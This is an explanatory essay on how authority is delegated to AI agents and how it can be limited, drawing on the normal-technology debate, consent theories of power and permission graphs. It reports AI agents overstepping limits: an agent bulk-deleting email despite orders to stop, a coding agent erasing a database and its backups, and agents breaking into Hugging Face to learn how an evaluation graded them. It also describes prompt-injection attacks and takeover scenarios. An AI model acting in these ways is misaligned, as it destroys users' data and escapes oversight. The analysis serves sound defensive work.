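# AI capability and AI power: how authority is delegated to AI systems, limited and withdrawn

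## The argument that capability is not power

An AI system's capability is what it can do when given a task and the means to carry it out. Its power is its ability to change the world outside itself. Systems often have much of one and little of the other. A program that beats every human at chess can only change the position on a board, while a rule of a few lines can halt trading on a stock exchange. Much of the argument over how dangerous advanced AI will be is about whether people can keep AI systems from gaining power as they become more capable.

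An ordinary office task shows the difference between capability and power. A manufacturer receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month and hands them to an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using software tools. The agent reads each invoice, finds the matching purchase order and delivery record, and works out what the company owes and to whom. It can then draft a payment, which a clerk checks and types into the bank's system. It can propose a payment by placing it in a queue for a manager to release. Or it can make the payment itself with the company's bank credentials, in which case the money leaves before anyone checks the payment.

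The model is equally skilled under every arrangement. Suppose it processes 10,000 invoices a month and gets one in a hundred wrong, which makes 100 errors. If it only drafts documents, a clerk receives 100 bad drafts. If it also makes the payments, the company sends 100 wrong transfers, and some of the recipients will not return the money. A better model would make fewer errors, but the company determines what consequences an error can have.

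Delegation means that a person or organisation, called the principal, lets an AI system act or decide on its behalf, as the company does here. Power over someone is narrower than power in general, and means the ability to affect that person's choices or interests. An AI agent that can hold back payments has power over a small supplier short of cash, even though the supplier delegated nothing.

Authority can also be divided into formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, and real authority, actual control over what the decision is. If an AI agent proposes payments and a manager must approve each one before it is released, the manager has formal authority. But if she has 160 working hours to review 10,000 invoices, she has less than a minute for each. If she approves whatever appears in the queue, real authority has moved to the agent, quite possibly without anyone choosing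 this, and no document records the change.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, similarly separate capability from autonomy, by which they mean how far developers design an AI agent to work without its user. They describe five versions of an agent with the same model, tools, computer and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States). At the lowest level of autonomy, the user is an operator who plans the work and calls for help when she wants it. Her role shrinks at each higher level, from collaborator to consultant, approver and finally observer. The paper describes these versions but does not test them. The examples make it plausible that a developer can set autonomy separately from capability, but they do not show how often developers do so.

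An AI agent's power also depends on its tools. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent with only a calculator could run all day without supervision and still affect very little. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats access to information as no less a constraint than the list of permitted actions. For example, an invoice system that cannot open the payroll files cannot leak anyone's salary. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, so a manager who consults the published scores before granting authority learns mostly about a system's capability rather than its autonomy.

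### Two steps from capability to loss of control

The best-known theory based on this distinction comes from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor. In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which calls AI "normal" in the sense that it resembles electricity or the internet. They argue that AI may transform the economy, but that people can and should stay in control of it, and don't need drastic policy or a technical breakthrough to do so. They present this as a worldview rather than a proof, and they exclude military AI.

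Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the quantity to study is power, "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence. A popular picture places species on a single scale of intelligence, with AI eventually passing the top. They object that intelligence has no clear definition across species, let alone a single scale, and, more importantly, that even a good measure of it would not capture power. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools have given them the power to alter the planet's climate, which their ancestors lacked.

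This piece of history supports their argument less than it seems to. Human power grew while the brain stayed much the same, but their argument needs evidence that a mind can improve enormously without gaining power, and the human record contains little of that. Early humans also made their own tools, so nobody had to delegate tools to them. They could reply that an AI system, unlike any early human, starts out in a world where people already own the machines, the bank accounts and the locks. That seems right, but it makes their argument depend on existing ownership rather than on human evolution.

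With intelligence out of the way, the fear about AI becomes a chain with two steps:

> rising capability → growing power → loss of control

In the first step, a system gains more effect on the world as it becomes more capable. In the second, a very powerful system acts against human interests and people can no longer stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the starting point, that AI systems will become more capable, and they expect capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely.

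Later developments support that concession. AI agents now write and run code, browse the web and operate office software through the screen. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told machine-learning researchers that capability in software engineering and AI research was advancing very rapidly. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) recounts how hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Agents with these capabilities can easily read an invoice and pay it.

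If capability will keep rising, people can either keep capable systems from getting much power or let them have it and try to ensure that they use it well. On the superintelligence view, a sufficiently capable AI will gain decisive power unless its goals fit human interests. Those who hold this view doubt that anyone can stop capable systems from gaining power, so they focus on alignment, the work of giving AI systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor focus instead on limiting the systems' power. For the manufacturer, their approach means a ceiling on payments and a fixed list of approved suppliers, while alignment means a model with no tendency to pay a fraudster.

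Most of the tools they recommend come from computer security and safety engineering. An operator gives a program only the permissions its task needs, monitors what it does, keeps its actions reversible, and installs a mechanism that stops it when it crosses a threshold. They consider human approval of every action an extreme arrangement with a very limited role. They also think organisations have good reason to use such tools. They argue that a system has to prove reliable on small matters before anyone trusts it with large ones, and that badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They acknowledge "an ever-present temptation" to let AI carry out bigger tasks from end to end, but expect the resulting risks to check it.

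The optimism in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay also rests partly on Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. They say that control is much more tractable if they are right. They predict, for instance, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The two-step argument does not depend on this belief, because a payment ceiling in the bank's computers binds a system however capable it is. But if a manager can lift the ceiling on request, a system's skill at persuasion would matter a good deal.

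### The case that power follows capability

The fullest reply comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and then surpass people at every important mental task. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* defends intelligence as a usable idea. It concedes that close comparisons are hopeless, and that nobody can settle whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein. But Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored that difference would predict both of them badly. The group argues that if AI ends up as far from humans as Mozart was from the shrew, the difficulty of close comparisons will not matter.

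They also accept control as a temporary part of a safety plan, since it suits the period when AI is near human level and gains time. They doubt it will work after that. Ordinary computer security assumes that the defender knows which programs are friendly, that attackers will put limited effort into any one target, and that they cannot rewrite the laws that protect the victim. Intelligence services can assume none of this, so they worry first about whether their own people are loyal. The group argues that an adversarial superintelligence would put everyone in the same position.

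Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, debated Narayanan on the Limitless Podcast. He agreed that capability and power are separable in principle but said they will tend to come together in practice. In his scenario, a company automates its own research and then has something immensely valuable. It tells the government that China is building the same thing and will let it loose in the economy. The government gives way, and power follows shortly after capability. Kokotajlo called this a prediction about social dynamics, not about the technology.

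The strongest argument for the superintelligence view is as follows. Each gain in capability makes an AI system more useful, so the people in charge of it give it more to do, and they do so faster when a rival already has. Engineers designed the remaining limits with weaker opponents in mind, and a system that plans better than any person will find gaps that no person foresaw. By then the only protection left is the system's own goals, so work on those goals has to come first, while people can still correct their mistakes. The two risks are separate, since eager users would give a system more to do even if it had no superhuman cunning, and a system that had it would find gaps even if every user were careful.

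The two camps agree on more than their labels suggest. Narayanan said in the debate that if AI systems run the factories, hold legal authority and own wealth, "we've already lost" as a matter of policy, whether or not a catastrophe follows. Kokotajlo agreed that a civilisation with only alignment left to rely on has already taken a great deal of risk. They disagree about whether people will let AI systems gain that much power.

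Narayanan answered that AI companies do not make that decision alone. Schools, banks, hospitals, law firms and government agencies will choose how much to hand over, and he thinks the public can stop them from trading away control for small gains in efficiency. When Kokotajlo compared advanced AI to an alien species whose numbers double every six months, Narayanan called the whole development "a choice that we will not make", then added, "We don't have to make, at least." He had first predicted that people will refuse, then corrected himself to say only that they can, which is easier to defend.

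### Limits outside the system

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restate their thesis that a long causal chain runs from a gain in capability to an effect on society, and that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. People can therefore intervene at many points. Many of the limits on AI's power, they write, "are (and should be) external to those systems", so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. In the invoice case, for example, the ceiling on daily transfers is in the bank's computers and the list of approved suppliers belongs to the purchasing department. Both stay the same if the manufacturer switches to a far better model.

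Narayanan had made the point more generally on a *New York Times* podcast earlier that year. The Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025) quotes him as saying that power is a property of the AI system and its environment together, and that the environment is something "we control". Whether that is true depends on who "we" refers to. The manufacturer controls its own permissions but not the bank's software, its suppliers' email accounts or the internet, which are all part of the environment in which its AI agent works.

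The phrase "are (and should be)" also combines a description with a recommendation. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, calling their thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction". But the two must be judged on different evidence. If companies hand over authority recklessly, the prediction that they would not is wrong, but the advice against doing so is as good as before.

The guide also does not fully settle how much self-improvement would matter. The main text says that external limits hold even if AI systems learn to build better AI systems, but a footnote allows that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if that happens. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan defended the framework only "unless and until" some such discontinuity occurs. The footnote's position seems safer. Limits in a bank's computers do not weaken because a model has improved, but people wrote the software, and a much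 better model may find mistakes in it.

On 9 October 2026, The Ezra Klein Show, a *New York Times* podcast, brought a shorter form of the argument to a wide audience in an interview with Narayanan titled *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). The programme introduced the interview by asking whether AI is a kind of "alien mind" or close enough to past revolutionary technologies that people already have a road map for it. The title is plainly true as a statement about definitions, as Kokotajlo had already granted, and the dispute is over what follows from it.

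### Three claims in one

People who say that capability is not power may be asserting any of these:

1. AI systems gain power only when people delegate it to them.
2. People can limit what they delegate.
3. People will in fact limit it.

The claim that power comes only by delegation would fail if the manufacturer's AI agent, which was permitted only to draft payments, found the bank password in a shared folder and used it. The claim could be saved by counting every careless lapse, such as leaving the password there, as delegation, but it would then be true by definition and would not help the manufacturer decide what to guard. Narayanan's own formula is more cautious, since an unlocked folder is part of the environment whether or not anyone meant the agent to open it.

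People's ability to limit what they delegate depends partly on technical details. Access to email, the web and supplier records may each look harmless, but together they may allow the AI agent to do something that no one at the company intended to permit. Limiting delegation also depends on whether the company still has people who can do the work. Once the clerks who used to handle invoices have left, a manager may have the right to take the job back from the agent but have no one else to do it.

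The last claim is about how people will behave. The manufacturer could require a manager's approval for every payment indefinitely, but it may reconsider when a competitor gets better prices by paying its suppliers within the hour. A case for governing delegation requires only that delegation is the main route to power and that limits on it can work. The more comforting conclusion, that AI will stay under human control, also requires people to apply those limits and keep applying them as the systems improve. Kapoor and Narayanan partly revised their view on this point in September 2026, when they wrote that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions to control their own systems.

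## Whose cooperation an AI system's power depends on

The claim that an AI system has only the power people give it is a version of a much older claim about rulers. According to a consent theory of power, a ruler can do only what other people help him do, and his power ends when they stop helping.

La Boétie wrote *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* as a student in sixteenth-century France. In it he asked why whole nations put up with a tyrant who has "no other power than the power they give him". A tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he needs some of his subjects to spy on and beat the others. La Boétie concluded that a tyrant will fall without a fight if people stop supporting him, like a giant statue that has lost its pedestal.

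La Boétie thought a tyrant depends on some people's support more than others'. He wrote that five or six people have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under those six, and six thousand more govern provinces or handle money under the six hundred. These people gain from the tyrant's rule and protect him better than his guards do. La Boétie also argued that subjects rarely refuse to obey because only the first generation has to be forced. Their children grow up under the tyrant and take his rule for granted.

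Two centuries later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that government must rest "on opinion only", because the governed are always stronger than those who govern them. By opinion he meant people's beliefs about whether the government benefits them, and about who has a right to rule and to own property. He thought fear could not be the foundation, because a tyrant alone can physically hurt only a few people, so anyone who fears him must already believe that others will carry out his orders. Even a despot who rules his subjects by force has to lead his guards "by their opinion".

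In *Reflections on Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) distinguished power from violence. She held that power belongs to people who act together and "always stands in need of numbers", while violence relies on instruments. This is narrower than the usual meaning of "power". A lone gunman can change a great deal, but for Arendt he is using violence and has no power. She pointed out that a government's superior weapons help it only while soldiers obey; in the Hungarian Revolution, the weapons changed hands within hours.

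Arendt did not believe that refusal always wins. She thought that violence can destroy power in a direct clash, and that Gandhi's campaign would have ended in massacre if he had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British. But Bernstein notes in *Violence* that she held up Denmark's protests against the deportation of Jews during the Second World War as a success for nonviolent resistance. This is at least a partial exception, because the Danes were resisting Hitler's Germany.

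Gene Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent resistance, brought the theory closer to practical guidance. His *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990) lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, the number of people who help, their skills, their habits and beliefs, material resources, and the ability to punish. All six come from outside the ruler, and people can restrict them by withholding cooperation. The effect depends on how many people and institutions refuse, and on how much the ruler needs them. Sharp adds that they must keep refusing even when the ruler punishes them for it.

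### Power to and power over

These writers were mostly concerned with command over other people, which is only one kind of power. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar distinguishes "power to", roughly the ability to do things, from "power over", a relation in which one party can get another to do what it otherwise would not. He says someone can exercise power over another person by changing how well their life goes, what options they have, or what they believe and want.

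The manufacturer's invoice agent has the power to make payments, and its power over a supplier short of cash can take all three forms. It can withhold the money, offer early payment only in return for a discount, or falsely report that a payment is on its way. Lazar would measure this power by its degree, scope and concentration. The degree is high if the supplier will go bankrupt without the money. The scope is narrow because the agent affects only payments. The concentration depends on how many suppliers are in the same position.

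This power could belong to the AI system or to the company. Lazar's rough test is that a system itself has power over someone if it can affect them substantially, could have acted otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. If the invoice agent pays every bill on the thirtieth day because the company told it to, the company has the power. The power may be the system's own if it has itself learned whom to pay first and pays faster than anyone can intervene. Lazar considers chatbots such as ChatGPT fairly clear cases of systems that have power over their users.

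Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and call certain advanced AI systems "de facto centers of power". They want the law to treat these systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. Their claim is about what the systems do, and they take no position on whether the systems are conscious. This view is compatible with the consent theory, because states and companies are also centres of power, and they too collapse when enough people stop working for them.

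Power over people need not harm them. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. It would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. Bales instead separates three ways in which people could lose power to AI systems:

- Domination: AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
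- Incapacitation: people lose the capacity to build a good life, for instance to find food, shelter and company.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

A person can lose power to do things even if no AI system ever tells her what to do. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure of power that reflects such losses. In the simplest case, someone who can be sure of attaining whichever of *k* goals she chooses has log₂ *k* bits of power. If automation reduces a clerk's choices from eight such goals to four, her power falls from three bits to two.

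The distinction also limits what people can achieve by refusing to cooperate. People who obey a ruler can end his power over them by disobeying, if they can bear the punishment. But the cash-strapped supplier never obeyed the invoice agent and can withdraw nothing except its goods. Only the people who contribute to the system's ability to act can take away its power.

### The people behind an invoice agent

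Every AI system needs several groups of people to keep cooperating. Operators give it tasks, account holders let it use their permissions, and data-centre staff keep its computers running. Often other people must also carry out its instructions, for example by shipping a parcel or signing a contract. When the invoice agent makes payments itself, it depends on at least the following people.

| Who | What they contribute | What happens if they stop |
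|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | The task, and the authority to pay | The work goes back to people |
| IT administrator | Logins for the company's records and bank account | The AI agent can neither check an invoice nor pay it |
| Bank | The transfers | No money leaves the account |
| AI developer and data-centre staff | The model and the computers it runs on | The AI agent stops until the company finds another provider |
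| Warehouse staff | Records of what arrived | The AI agent cannot tell which invoices are genuine |
| Suppliers | Goods and invoices | One supplier's refusal ends only its own trade |

As in La Boétie's pyramid, some refusals count for much more than others. Acting alone, the administrator or the bank can stop every payment, while a single supplier can stop very little. A refusal matters less when the company can easily get the same contribution elsewhere. For example, the manufacturer depends less on a data centre once it has a contract with a second one.

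None of these people obeys the invoice agent the way a soldier obeys a general. The data-centre technicians work for their employer and have probably never heard of the manufacturer, so they can't refuse to help it pay a particular bill. People often cooperate with an AI system in this way, by doing a job for someone else that the system benefits from.

A more serious difference is that La Boétie's subjects could bring the tyrant down by doing nothing, because he needed fresh help from them every day. Once the administrator has issued a login and the bank's computers execute transfers automatically, payments continue until somebody acts to stop them. If the AI agent only drafts payments, a clerk has 10,000 chances a month to refuse one by not typing it into the bank's system, but she loses them all if the agent pays directly. The company can partly restore the need for continued cooperation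 by issuing a login that expires every month, so that payments stop unless the manager renews it.

### Why people may not refuse

The administrator can cut off the invoice agent without asking anyone. Stopping a government, or an AI system that a whole industry relies on, takes many people, and each of them may wait for the others to go first.

In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model, a person's threshold is the number of others who must refuse before she will. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 refuses unprompted, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to refuse. Their two refusals are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the process continues until all 100 have refused.

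If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the person with threshold 0 still refuses, but nobody is willing to be second. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, yet the number of refusals falls from 100 to one. An observer of the second group would probably conclude that 99 people were content, even though almost all of them feel exactly as their counterparts in the first group do.

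Real people follow their thresholds less exactly than the model assumes. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome less sensitive to such accidents. In the example, if any one of the 99 refuses on a whim, there are two refusals, the people with threshold 2 join in, and the process runs to the end. However, others have to see the refusal, and it has to last long enough for them to respond.

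Sharp's remedy is for people to organise through unions, professional bodies, churches and local governments, which let them refuse together. A ruler who has destroyed such groups can deal with his opponents one by one. So the coordination problem is a reason to doubt that people will withdraw their cooperation from a widely used AI system, but it doesn't weaken the claim that the system needs their cooperation.

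The political theorist Steven Lukes raised a different difficulty, which is that the powerful may have produced the consent they rely on. Social Theory Applied's *Social Theory and the Problem of Power* (2013) quotes his suggestion that the supreme exercise of power is "to get others to have the desires you want them to have". People whose desires have been shaped in this way have no wish to refuse. La Boétie's account of children who grow up under a tyrant suggests something similar, and the shaping need not be deliberate. Bales notes that AI systems might influence civilisation indirectly by changing what people believe and prefer, which makes persuasion by AI a possible source of power in its own right.

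Lukes's objection is hard to test, since contented people and successfully manipulated people may behave the same way. Even if he is right, a ruler who must shape opinion still depends on it. But his objection does make continued cooperation weaker evidence of real approval. If the finance manager learns of the invoice agent's mistakes only from the agent's own reports, her decision to keep using it is poor evidence that it deserves her confidence.

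### When machines replace the people who could refuse

Hume's despot had to win over his guards because only people could do a guard's work. Automation could change that, as Arendt recognised in 1969. She wrote that robot soldiers might allow "one man with a pushbutton" to destroy anyone he pleased, and that only this development could end violence's dependence on power.

Suppose a ruler has 100 officials and needs the work of 50 to govern. If 51 refuse, he has 49 left and must give in. Then he begins to replace officials with machines that each do one person's work.

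| Officials replaced | Officials left | Refusals needed to stop the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 51 |
| 30 | 70 | 51 |
| 49 | 51 | 51, which is everyone |
| 60 | 40 | No number is enough |

As automation reduces the number of officials, the number of refusals needed stays at 51 for as long as refusal can work at all. Those 51 people are about half of the officials at first, then almost three quarters, then all of them, at which point one loyal official is enough to save the ruler. Automation therefore makes it harder for people to coordinate a refusal well before it makes refusal ineffective.

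In 2025 *AI-enabled coups* applied this reasoning to advanced AI. It argued that a small group could use AI to seize power because AI systems could do work that earlier plotters needed human supporters to do. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe two ways in which such power could become permanent. Heads of state have always relied on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who might remove them, and loyal AI systems could make these people unnecessary. Ordinary people have had a stake in how they are governed because rulers needed their labour, military service and cooperation, and automation could end that need too. Stead and Hobbs offer these as possible mechanisms and do not estimate how likely they are.

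A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines still depends on people, but those people may be less likely to refuse. In the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), Roger Berkowitz applied Arendt's warning to drones. He granted that somebody must build, program and maintain them, but thought that programmers and electricians can justify their work to themselves far more easily than soldiers can justify killing dissenters.

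An AI system's power may also depend on the cooperation of only a small group. According to Stead and Hobbs, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of the computing capacity for AI. A small group can agree on a refusal more easily than a nation can, but it is also easier for a ruler to bribe or threaten. And if a chip maker refuses to supply him, the chips he already has will keep working.

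Another reply is that the ruler comes to depend on the AI systems themselves. A participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who seizes power this way has to trust the AI and cannot easily use people to control it, so a human coup would make it easier for misaligned systems to take over. The AI systems would then be in the position of Hume's guards. If they had goals of their own, or if their developers had trained them to refuse unlawful orders, the ruler might be unable to command them. The general principle that rulers depend on others would still hold, but the 40 officials' refusal would still make no difference.

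Arendt herself thought that rule by violence alone defeats itself. She believed Stalin's successors relaxed the terror mainly because they saw that more of it would paralyse the country. This argument assumes that a country needs its people's work, so it would no longer hold if machines did most of the work, a possibility central to the worry about gradual disempowerment. That would require far more automation than exists now, since people still run the power stations, chip factories and data centres. In discussing AI takeover, Bales similarly concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI systems to gain extreme power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

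Even without a coup, and on a much smaller scale, automation can remove the people who might refuse. Suppose a director of the manufacturer orders payments to a company that his brother owns. When clerks handled the invoices, several people saw each payment and any of them could object. If the invoice agent pays whatever the director approves, he no longer needs those people's cooperation. His formal authority has not changed, but he has gained power because the company delegated the clerks' work to a machine.

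## What an AI agent can do with code, web access and payments

When the manufacturer sets up its invoice agent, it grants a few permissions, such as reading a mailbox, searching a database and perhaps logging in to a bank account. The agent's reach is everything it can affect by combining its tools and permissions. Reach is usually larger than the list of permissions suggests, because some permissions have no clear limits and several together can allow actions that none allows alone.

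### Bounded and open-ended permissions

A permission is bounded if the company can list, before granting it, everything the AI agent could do with it. It is open-ended if the effects depend on how other programs, websites or people respond, so that nobody can list them all. Only the first two permissions in the table below are bounded.

| Permission | What the invoice agent could do with it | What limits it |
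|---|---|---|
| Read the purchase-order table | Learn what the company ordered and at what price | The contents of the table |
| Add a payment to the manager's queue | Propose a wrong payment | The manager, if she checks |
| Run code | Anything a program on that computer can do, including using passwords stored there | The computer's settings and its network connection |
| Browse with a logged-in account | Anything the account's owner can do on that website | The website's rules for the account |
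| Send messages | Ask, promise or reveal things to anyone with an address | How the recipients respond |
| Spend money | Buy goods and services, including computing power | The balance or spending cap, and what sellers offer |
| Start further AI agents | Pass its permissions to other programs, which may pass them on again | The permissions it can pass on |

A spending cap limits how much money an AI agent can spend, but not what it does with the things it buys. With a cap of $500, the company can lose at most $500 directly, but the agent could use that money to rent a server and run code there that the company's own computers would block.

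### How permissions combine

Suppose the manufacturer lets its invoice agent read the accounts mailbox, edit supplier records, and release payments to the bank account listed in a supplier's record. Each permission looks modest because reading the mailbox changes nothing, editing records is clerical work, and payments can go only to suppliers on file.

An AI agent that combines code, web access and payments can decide who is paid. For example, it might read an email that a supplier has changed banks, enter the new account number and send the next payment there. If a fraudster wrote the email, the fraudster gets the money, even though the agent stayed within its permissions at every step. A rule that payments go only to accounts on file no longer protects the company, because the agent can change the file.

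The company can find such combinations by working outwards from what it has granted:

1. List everything the permissions let the AI agent read, change or start.
2. For each item, ask what else it makes possible, alone or with other items on the list, and add that.
3. Repeat until a full pass adds nothing new.

The result is a graph whose points are things such as the mailbox, the supplier records and the bank account. An arrow runs from one point to another if control of the first gives some control of the second. Some arrows require control of two or more starting points at once. The AI agent's reach is every point it can get to by following arrows, in any number of steps.

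With ten permissions, the company has only ten grants to approve, but there are 1,013 possible combinations of two or more (2¹⁰ − 10 − 1). The company can avoid checking them all by working outwards, because each pass either adds something or ends the search.

The graph can also show access that nobody granted. Suppose the company removes the permission to edit supplier records but still lets the AI agent read the mailbox and open links. If the supplier database sends its password-reset links to that mailbox, the AI agent can request a link, choose a new password and edit the records. Someone reviewing the permissions one at a time would probably miss this. Sending the reset links to a mailbox the AI agent can't read removes the arrow with little effort.

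The method shows the most the AI agent could affect, but not how likely the agent is to affect it. It also understates the agent's reach when nobody thought to include an arrow that belongs there.

Security specialists already warn about particular combinations of capabilities, including what the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside (Krebs on Security, 2026). The danger comes from prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in material it reads. The invoice agent could easily have all three capabilities, since it can see what every supplier charges, reads documents from strangers, and may answer suppliers' questions by email. A supplier could hide a line in an invoice telling the agent to reply with competitors' prices. If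 a clerk sends the replies instead, the attacker loses that way of getting the data out.

Arrows can also cross from one organisation to another. According to Krebs on Security, the makers of an AI coding assistant called Cline used an AI system to sort incoming reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Any GitHub user could submit a report, and in January 2026 an attacker submitted one with an instruction hidden in its title. After exploiting several more weaknesses, the attacker got a malicious package into an official Cline update. The update installed a different AI agent, OpenClaw, with full system access on thousands of computers whose owners had authorised only Cline. To foresee this, the owners would have needed a graph that included the system Cline's makers used to sort reports.

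### What current products ask for

The AI agents that companies now sell to the public have no fixed job, so they request broader permissions than the invoice agent, which has only one job.

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called dots, in September 2026 for subscribers to its Pro plan. OpenAI's Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), describes an agent with its own cloud computer that can work around the clock and connect to more than 4,000 apps. Users choose which apps to connect and what the dot may do on its own, and they can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. On 2 December the company extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that dots can now also sign in to websites through a password manager.

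Meta's Muse can send email, book travel, open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for its user, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half. Regular use was lower, with just over 3 million people giving Muse at least one prompt a week, according to internal data from some weeks after the launch cited in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. The two counts may come from different weeks, and neither shows how many people connected a bank card or an inbox, which would matter more for judging how much authority they handed over.

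Both companies keep some secrets from their own AI agents. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that passwords and card numbers go into a separate store that Muse can't read, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). This should prevent the agent from leaking a password, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do once it has logged in, because the website shows the same pages and buttons whether or not the agent can read the password.

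Payments have tighter controls so far. In November OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot buy things with its user's card. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the user first reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. The payment network issues a substitute card number for the purchase, with its own security code and expiry date, only after the user approves.

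OpenAI does not intend to keep asking users to approve each purchase. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company expects users to approve purchases in advance, within spending limits, product categories or time periods. Such a standing permission is a mandate, and it puts a known limit on how much money the user can lose, although choosing that limit is a separate problem. For example, a user who allows $150 a week on groceries for 12 weeks can lose at most $1,800 and avoids perhaps dozens of fingerprint scans. A mandate would suit the manufacturer even better, since nobody can give careful approval by fingerprint 10,000 times a month.

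Sellers can also limit what an AI agent can do, whatever its user has allowed. Steele reports that Amazon moved to block Muse from shopping on its site almost immediately, and that United Airlines announced restrictions on AI agents' access to its digital platforms.

Coding agents need broader permissions than a shopping assistant does because their work consists of running commands. OpenAI (2026), describing how it runs its own coding agent, Codex, says that security teams need to govern what such agents can access, which systems they can interact with, and when a person must approve an action. The teams also need records that explain what an agent did. A programmer's computer often holds the keys to the company's servers, so an agent with permission to run commands there can often change the product customers are using.

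### Two accidents

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, was trying out OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's own computer and acts without waiting for a prompt. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox in bulk. According to Krebs on Security, she repeatedly told it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

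In the other accident, a coding agent deleted a company's entire production database and all the backups with a single call to a cloud provider, according to the company's founder. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) relays his account, which he gave in April. The agent was made by Cursor and ran Anthropic's Claude Opus model.

Both accounts come from the people who suffered the damage, and two cases can't show how often such things happen, but they show where the limits failed. Yue's rule was a sentence in the AI agent's instructions, and the agent still had permission to delete mail. Lambert, who built an AI assistant for his own phone, argues that such a rule fails because the control and the thing it controls are in the same place. He put the control in the software around the model instead. If the mail program had required Yue to confirm every deletion, her messages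 would have survived however badly the model misinterpreted her instructions.

The founder's company had backups as a safeguard outside the model, but the AI agent could reach them too, so they gave no protection against its mistakes. A company that graphs what an AI agent can reach should therefore include its safeguards and check whether any arrow leads to them.

### Least privilege and the general assistant

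In computer security, the standard way to prevent excessive access is the rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its task needs. The rule is fairly easy to apply to the invoice agent. It needs to read invoices, purchase orders and delivery records, and to add payments to a queue, but it doesn't need to edit supplier records. If 20 suppliers change banks in a month, a clerk can telephone each one and enter the new details herself, which is little work compared with processing 10,000 invoices.

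The rule assumes a known task, but a general assistant doesn't have one. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes dots as "always-on agents built to handle everything", and nobody can list in advance all the permissions such an agent will need. Krebs on Security similarly notes that OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to its user's digital life. Each permission that a cautious user withholds prevents the assistant from doing some tasks.

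One compromise is for the assistant to start with very little authority and ask for more when a task requires it, but this takes the user's time and attention. OpenAI's earlier agent Operator had to ask before it submitted an order or sent an email, and Futurism objected that this undercut the idea of an agent acting on the user's behalf.

Some of the most attractive uses also require an agent to have information before it has a reason to ask for it. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The dot can wait to ask for approval until it is ready to request the refund. But to notice the price drop, it must know about the purchase, probably from an email or an order history, before anyone has given it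 a task involving televisions.

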